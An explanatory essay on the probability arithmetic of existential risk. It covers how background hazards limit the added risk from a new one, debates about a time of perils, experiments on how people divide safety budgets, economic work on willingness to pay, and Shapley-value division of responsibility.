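| Period | Ceiling (points) | Added contribution (points) | Total risk | Chance that the new hazard strikes first |
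|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 81.9 | 7.8 | 25.9% | 8.6% |
| 41 years | 44.0 | 14.8 | 70.8% | 23.6% |
| 100 years | 13.5 | 8.6 | 95.0% | 31.7% |
| 200 years | 1.8 | 1.6 | 99.8% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | almost 100% | 33.3% |

The added contribution peaks near year 41 and is almost zero by year 1,000. If the background rate stays constant, any hazard looks negligible over a long enough period, because the other dangers would have caused a catastrophe by then anyway.

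At a constant hazard rate, the expected time to catastrophe is one divided by the rate, regardless of the period considered. The new hazard shortens it from 50 years to 33. Over a century, the new hazard has a 31.7% chance of striking first. That is nearly four times the amount it adds to the total risk, because in about three quarters of those futures another danger would have struck later in the same century.

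When catastrophe comes earlier, people lose what they would have done and enjoyed in the intervening time. Here they lose 16.7 years on average, or about 130 billion years of life for a population of eight billion. The added contribution at any date is the extra chance that humanity's future has already ended by then, so adding it up over all dates gives the same 16.7 years. The added contribution at a distant date alone leaves out nearly all of this loss, much as the lifetime chance of dying doesn't reflect the benefit of curing cancer. Cumulative hazard doesn't have this problem, since the new hazard adds 0.01 to it every year.

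### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

Both dangers in the example are state risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, as the risks from asteroids and nuclear arsenals do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes these from transition risks, which humanity incurs once, while going through a change, such as starting up a new kind of machine that will either prove safe or destroy everything. In an interview with Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Andy Fitch said that people need to deal with state risks quickly and with transition risks carefully.

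A hazard's timing can change its effect on expected survival time without changing how much it adds to the century's total risk. Suppose the background rate is 2% a year and someone plans an experiment with a one-off 20% risk of catastrophe. The experiment adds 2.7 percentage points to the century's total risk whether it happens at the start or in year 50. But it reduces expected survival time by 10 years if it happens at the start, and by only 3.7 years if it happens in year 50. By then there is a 63% chance that another danger has already struck, and if none has, humanity has already survived 50 years.

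### Whether the danger will pass

The ceiling in the table falls to zero only because the background rate never changes. Many people who think existential risk is high expect it to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will drop to a low level and stay there if humanity survives long enough. Ord told Fitch that human-made risks first exceeded natural ones with the atomic bomb, and that the present period is probably the most dangerous humanity will ever face.

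If the 2% rate lasts for 50 years and then drops to zero, background risk reaches 63% and stops rising. A new hazard of 1% a year over the same 50 years adds 14.5 points, whether risk is measured over a thousand years or a million. If the new hazard persisted after the others ended, it would eventually add the remaining 37 points.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a model of technology and catastrophe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that lasting survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard over all future time finite. The rate doesn't have to reach zero. If it starts at 2% a year and halves every 50 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 24%. If it instead equals 1/(50 + t) a year, where t is the time in years, it also starts at 2% and falls to 1% after 50 years and 0.1% after 950, but the chance of surviving indefinitely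 is zero.

### What the survival record can show

Natural dangers alone would allow a very long future. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how likely humanity's survival so far would be at different extinction rates. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a million if the annual probability of natural extinction were one in 14,000, and one in ten if it were one in 87,000. The limit of one in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is also based on a one-in-ten chance of survival, but over the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed.

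Only a species that has survived can study its own record, so humans may just have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates were high, the survivors would mostly be those who developed science unusually quickly, and they would see a short record. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for this selection effect changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if developing science takes a long and almost fixed time, which they consider implausible.

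Humanity's long survival is not evidence that human-made dangers are small, because they are too recent. But a risk of 20% per century can't have been normal, since the chance of surviving 2,000 such centuries is less than one in 10¹⁹³. If the risk is that high today, it must have risen.

It is harder to say whether risk will fall again. In an online discussion, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant argued that a temporary rise in risk is no stranger than a permanent one, so nobody should give the time of perils less than a 10% chance without strong evidence for an alternative. Another replied that a short peril followed by very low risk is only one of many possibilities, such as risk that keeps rising or oscillates slowly. The first participant admitted overlooking oscillation but still doubted that such general reasoning could justify extreme confidence.

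### Thorstad's argument

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works out what follows if the danger doesn't pass. *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a model by Ord in which each century carries the same extinction risk, r, and is worth v if humanity survives it. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to complete 1/r centuries, including this one, or five if r is 20%.

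Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If the risk is the same in every century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected future, however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future that lasts five centuries on average, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching one that lasts 50. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would add only one century, because the risk in later centuries would stay the same.

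If we compare equal reductions in percentage points instead, reducing risk is worth less the higher we think the risk is. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. In one version, the value of each century grows, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one and the hundredth 10,000 times as much. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but 495 if it is 2%. In another version, the value of each century stays constant, but people can cut the risk in every century. At a 20% risk, a 10% cut would gain only five ninths of a century, and a 90% cut would gain 45 centuries.

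A time of perils changes the result much more. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently, and let S be the value of the safe future to someone who has just reached it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term is at most one century, but S can be huge. The table shows Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the peril.

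| Length of the peril | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The peril has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. The later risk in the last column, 0.01% per century, is slightly below the limit of one in 870,000 a year for natural extinction, so human-made risk would have to almost disappear.

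In this model, a higher risk per century (r) can make reducing risk more or less valuable, depending on how many centuries the peril lasts (N). The larger term is proportional to r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is greatest when r is 1/N. Raising r from 2% to 20% makes the same 10% cut about eight times as valuable if the peril lasts two centuries, but about a fifth as valuable if it lasts 20.

### Background risk in later centuries

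In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie supposed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, in a world where a population of ten billion could otherwise survive for another million years. They left out other dangers, so in their calculation averting one biological catastrophe saved the entire million years.

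Thorstad adds the other dangers. If biological risk is 0.5% per century, the cost of saving a year of life depends on the total risk as follows:

| Total risk per century | Cost if the spending reduces biological risk in every century | Cost if it reduces biological risk only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.50 | $50 |
| 20% | $200 | $1,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so whether biosecurity is a better use of money can depend on the background risk.

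Raising the other dangers from 0.5% to 19.5% per century makes a one-century reduction in biological risk 20 times less cost-effective. This is mostly because people saved from a pandemic face the other dangers again in every later century. The ceiling within a single century explains little of the drop, since the increase lowers the chance of surviving the other dangers this century by only about a fifth.

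Thorstad also objects to quoting reductions in the total risk over very long periods. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could last another billion years on Earth. That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, risk would have to be below two in a million per century, and a generation that can affect only its own century can't bring that about.

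### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's conclusion depends on how confident we are that the danger won't pass. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, for a weighted average of 1.7 centuries. About 94% of that average comes from the 1% possibility, so Thorstad would have to be extremely confident that the danger won't pass to remove its influence. For this reason, a participant in the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, prefers an analysis by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that allows for uncertainty about the long-run risk.

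*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also argues that the future could be so large that even a tiny chance of reaching it matters. At a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, the chance of surviving a billion years is only about 0.0045%. But one estimate of the number of people who could ever live is 10⁵², and 0.0045% of that is still about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷. This reply works only for someone willing to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes settle a decision. Thorstad notes that many philosophers regard that as fanaticism.

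A commenter in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, another online discussion, argued in Thorstad's defense that the easiest way to prevent extinction in one year is to postpone it to the next. Preventing a catastrophe now might therefore do little to raise the chance of ever reaching safety. This objection is serious if the same conditions would soon produce another catastrophe, but weak if the danger was a transition risk that humanity had to get through only once.

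### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that the specific improvements people mention are too small. For example, uniting everyone under one government would give the leaders of a country with 5% of the world's population only 20 times as many people to care about. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or a pathogen that travelers could carry between planets.

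Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the perils, so it is incomplete for anyone who expects AI to bring lasting safety. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper complained that this possibility is the main reason most believers accept the hypothesis. Another thought that one paper couldn't cover everything.

The third reason is economic growth, which Thorstad considers one of the best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 2% a year and lasts 50 years, the risk of not surviving it is 63%. Passing through it twice as fast reduces the risk to 39%, while staying there forever makes catastrophe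 eventually certain.

This assumes that safer stages lie ahead. If they don't, catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. Faster growth then can't make catastrophe more likely, but it can bring it forward, as the new hazard did in the first example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten humanity's expected survival in this case.

In the model, risk might fall because a planner can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the rate falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of lasting survival.

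In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, so a new hazard could add up to 65 percentage points to existential risk, even over an unlimited period. They chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

Transition risks weaken the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed one-off risk, developing them all sooner brings those risks forward without changing their total. But if rushing makes each technology more dangerous, faster growth can increase the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that, if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

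Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result applies only when every technology that affects risk speeds up equally. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while other technologies accelerate, and the chance of lasting survival falls to zero. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site, goes further than their model when it sums up the lesson for executives as "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

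Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, for treating consumption as the source of danger when most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them toward it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology raises the hazard rate, addresses Thorstad's criticism.

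The most doubtful assumption is that one planner decides how much to spend on safety. Countries share the benefits of safety, so each would rather leave the cost to others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. In a 2019 online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the model, a commenter argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they already consume. If that fear keeps the hazard rate up, growing wealth will not end the time of perils, and the ceiling will still fall to zero over a long enough period.

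## Deciding which risk to reduce first

Removing an independent hazard raises the chance of survival by that hazard's standalone risk times the chance of surviving everything else. The gain therefore has the same ceiling as the risk added by a new hazard.

If a biological danger has a 1% chance of ending humanity's future and an AI danger has a 99% chance, humanity has a 0.99% chance of surviving both. Removing the biological danger raises that chance to 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. If there were no AI danger, removing the biological danger would gain a full percentage point, a hundred times as much. When both dangers are present, removing the AI danger instead of the biological one gains 98 points.

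The 0.01 points don't include the time humanity gains by delaying a catastrophe. If the biological danger would strike in 2030 and the AI danger in 2040, removing the biological danger also gives humanity ten more years in one future out of 100, or 0.1 years on average. The extra chance of survival is worth more than those 0.1 years only if surviving both dangers would give humanity more than 1,000 further years.

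Reducing one risk makes it more valuable to reduce the other, so two projects can be worthwhile together even when neither is worthwhile alone. For example, if two independent dangers each have an 80% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of survival is 4%. Removing one danger raises that chance by 16 percentage points, and removing both raises it by 96. If each project costs as much as people would pay for a 30-point gain, neither seems worth funding alone, but together they cost the equivalent of 60 points and gain 96.

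A danger that neither project affects doesn't change which project is better. A third danger with a 99% chance of causing catastrophe would cut the gain from each project to a hundredth of its size, which might persuade people to spend the money on something else, but it would cut both gains in the same proportion. Risks in later centuries similarly limit the value of any reduction in this century's risk, as Thorstad argued, without changing which of two reductions is larger.

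### How to divide a budget

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one danger and a 50% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 5%. A budget could raise either chance by 20 percentage points, or be split to raise both by proportionally less.

| Spending on the first danger | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
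|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Half | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Nothing | 10% | 70% | 7% |

Adding 20 percentage points triples the first chance, from 10% to 30%, but raises the second by only two fifths, from 50% to 70%. The overall chance is the product of the two, so it rises by the same proportion as the one that is increased.

Elga and colleagues solved the problem for any number of independent dangers, assuming that every dollar spent on a danger raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. Let s be the chance of surviving a danger before any spending, and a the amount by which the whole budget would raise it. The next dollar does the most good when spent on the danger with the lowest s/a. They call this ratio "complacency", because a high value is a reason not to worry. It is low if survival is unlikely or if spending would raise the chance of survival a lot.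 In the example, it is 0.5 for the first danger and 2.5 for the second.

Spending the whole budget on a danger raises its ratio by 1. The best plan is to spend on the danger with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the next lowest, then split spending so that the two ratios rise together until they reach the third, and so on. In the example, the first danger should get all the spending until it has received two whole budgets. Humanity would then have a 50% chance of surviving each danger.

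It is often best to split the budget between two dangers. In the study's comparison, one improvement raises the chance of surviving the first danger from 4% to 9%, and the other raises the chance of surviving the second from 40% to 80%. The ratios of current chance to possible gain are 0.8 and 1. If the same budget could buy either improvement, the best split would put 60% toward the first danger and 40% toward the second. That gives a 3.9% chance of surviving both, compared with 3.6% if the whole budget goes to the first danger and 3.2% if it goes to the second.

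Reducing the larger risk first has a further advantage when a project removes a fixed fraction of a risk. Halving the 90% risk in the first example raises overall survival from 5% to 27.5%, while halving the 50% risk raises it only to 7.5%. Halving the larger risk removes more percentage points, and each point removed also adds more to overall survival.

### How people divide it

Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to people in the United States in late 2023 and early 2024, and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who finished and passed a comprehension check. Participants played the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent dangers to minimize the chance that any of them would happen. For each danger, they saw its probability and how much difference spending the whole budget on it would make.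 Everyone received $3 regardless of how well they answered.

Each participant solved six of 120 problems. To make the right answers vary, the researchers listed 120 different ways of dividing the money, then generated random problems until they had, for each division, a problem whose best answer nearly matched it. Participants therefore couldn't do well on all the problems by following a simple habit, such as always splitting the money equally.

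The 783 participants in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which here runs from 0, when one danger gets everything, to 1.10, when all three get equal shares. The best answers averaged 0.83 and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. Some of this gap may come from averaging, because the study's statistical test suggests that the researchers compared average answers for each problem. If half the participants give everything to one danger and half to another, their average answer is an even split between the two, even though nobody chose that split.

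Participants also responded too weakly to low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a model in which people treat the chance of survival and the effect of spending as two separate considerations, instead of dividing one by the other. Participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight that would best reproduce the right answers, but gave the chance of survival only about 27%. The model's correlation with their average answers was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the optimal plan. Participants were not simply adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them. Anyone who did that would have given all the money to the danger that spending reduces most, and few answers fitted this pattern.

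Perhaps the arithmetic was too hard. In a second experiment, 797 new participants saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another 492 also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on it would multiply that chance. This second group could tell which risk to spend money on first just by looking for the largest factor.

Neither change helped. The correlation between the average answers and the optimal plan was 0.52 in both groups, lower than in the first experiment, and the fitted weight on the chance of survival fell by more than half. The factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group given them failed the check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues report that the wording did not significantly change how people divided the money. One of their tests could not have found a difference, because it compared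 the average share per danger, which is always a third, but a regression designed to avoid this problem found no significant difference either.

The study has several limits, most of which Elga and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The dangers were abstract, with no story or date attached. Nobody knows why people used the rule of thumb that the model describes.

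The most important limit is the assumption that every dollar buys the same amount of safety. The first dollars usually buy the most. Suppose that in the example with survival chances of 10% and 50%, half the budget would raise either chance by 15 points and the other half would add only 5 more. Spending everything on the first danger would still give a 30% × 50%, or 15%, chance of surviving both, but an even split would give 25% × 65%, or about 16%. Spreading money around may therefore be a good habit that people applied to a task where it didn't fit, but that would not explain why they paid so little attention to the chance of survival.

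### The opposite bias

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found that people give too much priority to the biggest obstacle when success requires two independent things to go right, as when a new product has to work and find buyers. In one example, the first requirement has a 20% chance and the second a 40% chance, so the chance of success is 8%. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would increase it to 14%. People preferred to improve the weaker chance, even when the alternative was raising the 40% to 74%, which would have given 14.8%. The researchers had expected people to prefer improving the stronger chance, because 30 points sounds like more than 15.

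The bias appeared across nine experiments with 3,653 participants. People put more effort into improving the weaker chance, and protected it when they had to choose which one to cut. Managers showed the same preference in a business scenario with no numbers.

Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should compare complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk. They didn't test this, and the evidence from Lewis and colleagues is mixed. Participants still favoured improving the weaker chance even when they were shown the overall chance of success. But the bias disappeared when they chose between two separate lotteries with the same probabilities. Lewis and colleagues think that people who manage an existing risk compare the obstacles with one another, which makes the worst one stand out. Labels alone may therefore not be enough, but presenting each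 plan as a separate future might work.

A single tendency could produce both studies' results, even though they seem to contradict each other. In the 20% and 40% example, the two improvements are equally good, so any preference for the weaker chance is a bias. In the problems that Elga and colleagues set, the best answer often gives most of the money to one danger. Someone who always gives 70% of the money to the danger that humanity is least likely to survive would give it too much when the two dangers should get equal shares, but too little in the example with chances of 10% and 50%, where that danger should get everything. The format may matter too, since asking people to divide money among three dangers encourages them to give something to each. Neither study tests these explanations.

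Both mistakes are possible with existential risks. Suppose one project would raise the chance of surviving one danger from 10% to 12%, and another would raise the chance of surviving a second danger from 50% to 65%. The second project is better because it gives a 6.5% chance of surviving both dangers, while the first gives 6%. Someone who always worked on the greatest danger would choose the first.

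### When the chance of survival hardly matters

Elga and Vasco Grilo, who thinks the real risks are small, discussed online whether any of this affects actual decisions. Grilo's rule is to spend everything on the project that removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar, at least until returns diminish. The rule doesn't account for the chance of surviving each danger. In Elga's version of the problem, cutting the risk from a danger that humanity survives with probability s₁ by one point is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as cutting the risk from a danger that it survives with probability s₂ by one point.

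If neither risk exceeds 10%, that ratio can't exceed 1.11. Following Grilo's rule then leads to the wrong project only if the two are within 11% of each other in points per dollar, and nobody can estimate that so precisely. On Ord's estimates, reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth about 7% more than reducing the risk from engineered pandemics by the same amount. If the risk from AI were 50%, it would be worth almost twice as much, and at 90% almost ten times as much.

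So the participants' neglect of survival chances would do little harm if Grilo is right about the risks. When humanity is very likely to survive every danger, the ratio s/a depends almost entirely on a, which the participants took into account fairly well. Their neglect showed up in the experiment because the survival chances there could be as low as 1%.

Grilo also wondered whether people should try to avoid the catastrophes at all if the chance of survival is below 0.1%, as in one of the study's illustrations. Tripling that chance would gain about 0.15 percentage points, which in a world of eight billion people is equivalent to saving about 12 million lives, before counting future generations. Whether that is worth doing depends on what it costs and what else the money could buy.

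### Choosing a career

Most people have a career to spend, not $100 million. Jonas Moss, in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a post on the EA Forum, supposes that someone can reduce the probability of one catastrophe from p to p − d, but only by spending a whole career on it. The best choice is then the danger with the highest value of

d / (1 − p)

This restates the rule of Elga and colleagues, since 1 − p is the chance of surviving the danger. Lowering the danger's probability by d multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 1 + d/(1 − p).

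Moss's example gives AI a 90% chance of ending the world, biological dangers 10% and asteroids 1%. A career that reduces the AI risk by one in a million is as valuable as one that reduces the biological risk by nine in a million or the asteroid risk by 9.9 in a million. To justify choosing biosecurity over AI safety, someone would therefore have to be at least nine times as effective in it.

That threshold depends heavily on the risk from AI. If other people's work reduced that risk to 50%, being 1.8 times as effective would be enough. On Ord's estimates, a 7% advantage would be enough, so most people could choose the field that suits them best.

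Moss shows that someone unsure of the probabilities can use the average of each, provided that the uncertainties about different dangers are unrelated. A commenter doubted this, because some unknowns, such as whether civilization could recover from a collapse, affect many dangers at once. Moss replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics.

The disagreement can matter a lot when risk is high. Suppose the risk from AI is equally likely to be 99% or 81%, which averages 90%. If a career in biosecurity would help only where AI risk is 81%, the required advantage falls from nine times to 4.7 times. If it would help only where AI risk is 99%, the required advantage rises to 90 times. A biologist therefore needs to ask how likely humanity is to survive AI in the futures where better biosecurity would make a difference.

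### How much to spend

All these rules are for dividing a fixed amount of money or effort. How much people should give up for safety is a separate question. Economists have studied it by asking what individuals would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and their results seem to conflict.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "dead-anyway" effect. People usually value money more if they live to spend it, so someone who will probably die has less reason to hold on to it and will pay more for the same reduction in risk. They illustrate this with Russian roulette. Removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun reduces the chance of dying by one in six, and so does removing one of four bullets. People tend to think removing the only bullet is more valuable, but a player who would still face three bullets has an even chance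 of dying anyway, and so has less to lose by paying. Someone who cares about money only while alive, and values every dollar equally, should pay up to a sixth of their wealth to remove the only bullet and up to a third to remove one of four.

A "high-payment" effect works in the other direction, because each dollar people give up makes the next one harder to spare. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, while an individual who faced that entire 10% risk probably wouldn't pay that much. The dead-anyway effect tends to outweigh the high-payment effect when the initial risk is high and the reduction is small.

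Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that people will pay less to reduce a particular risk of death when they might die of something else. The effect can be substantial if the other risk is large, but is negligible if that risk is small.

The two results are compatible because Pratt and Zeckhauser vary the risk that the payment would reduce, while Eeckhoudt and Hammitt vary a separate risk that would remain. The next table shows both effects for someone who values a dollar left to heirs a fifth as much as a dollar they live to spend.

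| Risk to be reduced | Other risk of dying | Most they would pay to cut the first risk by one point (share of wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.86% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.86% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.29% |
| 90% | None | 2.8% |

In the last two rows, the person will probably die, so money is worth much less to them. But the payment raises their chance of survival by a full percentage point in the last row and by only a tenth of a point in the second-to-last, because there the other risk would kill them in nine cases out of ten.

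A second paper by the same economists, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, gives the standard formula for how much wealth a person would exchange for a small reduction in risk, per unit of risk:

(value of living − value of dying) / (expected value of an extra dollar)

A higher risk of death reduces the bottom of this fraction. If the extra risk comes from another cause, it also reduces the top, because averting the first danger no longer guarantees survival. The top falls by a larger proportion than the bottom if money has some value after death, and by the same proportion if it has none, in which case the other risk doesn't change the fraction.

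Wealth saved for the distant future has no value if humanity goes extinct first. People should be willing to give up 1.1% of such wealth to cut a 10% risk by one percentage point, whether or not they also face another risk of 90%. They should be willing to give up 9.1% to cut a 90% risk by one point. These relative values match the rule of Elga and colleagues, in which cutting a risk by one point is worth more when humanity is less likely to survive that risk.

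Unlike savings, money spent today buys things people can enjoy even if a catastrophe comes later. If people have to pay for safety by cutting this year's spending on food and holidays, a background risk of 90% reduces the sacrifice worth making to about a tenth of what it would be otherwise. A high background risk is therefore a reason to give up less present enjoyment for safety, but not a reason to keep saving for a future that may never come rather than spend those savings on safety.

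*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. Someone with access to these can trade money they would leave at death for money in life, or the reverse. Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves say that if such markets were complete and fair, a group's total willingness to pay would not depend on how its risk was distributed. The objection is reasonable for individual deaths, but insurance can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

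Pratt and Zeckhauser also argue that governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect. A dying patient might sensibly spend everything on a slim chance of a cure, but taxpayers still have good uses for their money. They show that if people were equally wealthy and didn't yet know who would be at risk, they would want each public dollar to prevent as many deaths as possible, whether it went to a few people at high risk or to many at low risk.

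That rule treats a percentage point off anyone's risk as equally valuable, which resembles Grilo's rule more than Elga's. It suits risks to separate people, because saving one patient is worthwhile even if another dies. But existential dangers all threaten the same humanity, so escaping one achieves little if another proves fatal.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

When people survive the catastrophes, background danger can also make them willing to give up more to prevent one. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, begin with a future disaster that is certain to halve consumption unless people avert it. If this were the only disaster, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If a second disaster would also halve consumption, they would give up as much as 40% to prevent the first, because the second would leave them poorer and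 poorer people value each remaining dollar more.

This result requires relative risk aversion greater than 1, which means that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck set it to 2 in this example and note that most estimates range from 2 to 5 or higher.

In this model, the presence of one danger makes it more valuable to remove another, while an existential risk makes it less valuable to remove other existential risks. This difference remains even when the disasters are larger. If each would cut consumption by 90%, people would give up 82% of their consumption to prevent one that came alone, and 89% if the other was also coming. A second disaster in the model always does further harm to people who are already poor, but after an extinction there is nobody left to harm.

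The costs also interact. People would give up 60% of their consumption to prevent both disasters that halve it, not 80%, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, preventing one is worthwhile, but preventing both is worse than preventing one. With the two 80% dangers, by contrast, neither project was worthwhile alone, but both were worthwhile together.

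Averting the worst catastrophe first can therefore be a mistake. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people would give up as much as half their consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it would cost a third of their consumption. For each of the other two, they would give up as much as three eighths, and the cost would be a fifth. If they could avert only one, it should be the first, but when they can avert more, the best plan is to avert the other two and accept the first.

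Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven real dangers: a major pandemic, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. By their estimates, each would be worth averting if judged by itself. With a risk aversion of 2, however, society should avert all except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They describe the underlying numbers as speculative, and different values would change the lists.

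Many projects reduce both existential risk and the risk of smaller catastrophes. Better vaccines might prevent a pandemic that would end humanity's future and also one that would kill a tenth of the population and impoverish the rest. In the example of a 99% risk of existential catastrophe from AI in 2040, preventing extinction by disease in 2030 adds only a hundredth as much to humanity's chance of lasting survival as it would without the AI risk. But nearly everyone killed by the smaller pandemic would still lose at least ten years of life, so preventing it could be the better reason to develop the vaccines.

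## Dividing responsibility when several hazards would each be enough

To choose between two projects, people only need to know how far each would lower total risk. But those reductions are a poor guide to who is responsible for the risk. When the two companies' machines each carry an independent 90% risk, the total risk is 99%, and removing either machine would lower it by only 9 points. If each company were held responsible for just those 9 points, the other 81 would be assigned to neither.

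Those 81 points are the futures in which both machines would be fatal. Out of 100 equally likely futures, only the first machine would be fatal in nine, only the second in nine, and both in 81, which leaves one in which humanity survives.

### Splitting the total with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among the people who jointly produce it. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total when people join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

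| Order | First company adds (points) | Second company adds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First company, then second | 90 | 9 |
| Second company, then first | 9 | 90 |
| Average | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The two shares now sum to 99. When each hazard can be fatal by itself, the method amounts to dividing every ruined future equally among the hazards that would have ruined it. Each company therefore gets the nine futures that it alone would have ruined and half of the 81 that both would have ruined. In the running example, the new hazard gets 27.5 points and the background dangers get 67.5, the same as their crude probabilities when each is equally likely to strike first.

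AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, a guide to explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, says that only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the total, identical contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never changes the total gets nothing. These properties are useful for dividing a bill. If a government made developers pay into a fund in proportion to the risk they create, charging each company for 9 points would raise less than a fifth as much as charging for the full 99.

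But a company's share also depends on how much risk other companies create. If a third company builds the same kind of machine, total risk rises to 99.9% and each share falls to 33.3 points. The first two companies would pay a third less, although their machines are as dangerous as before.

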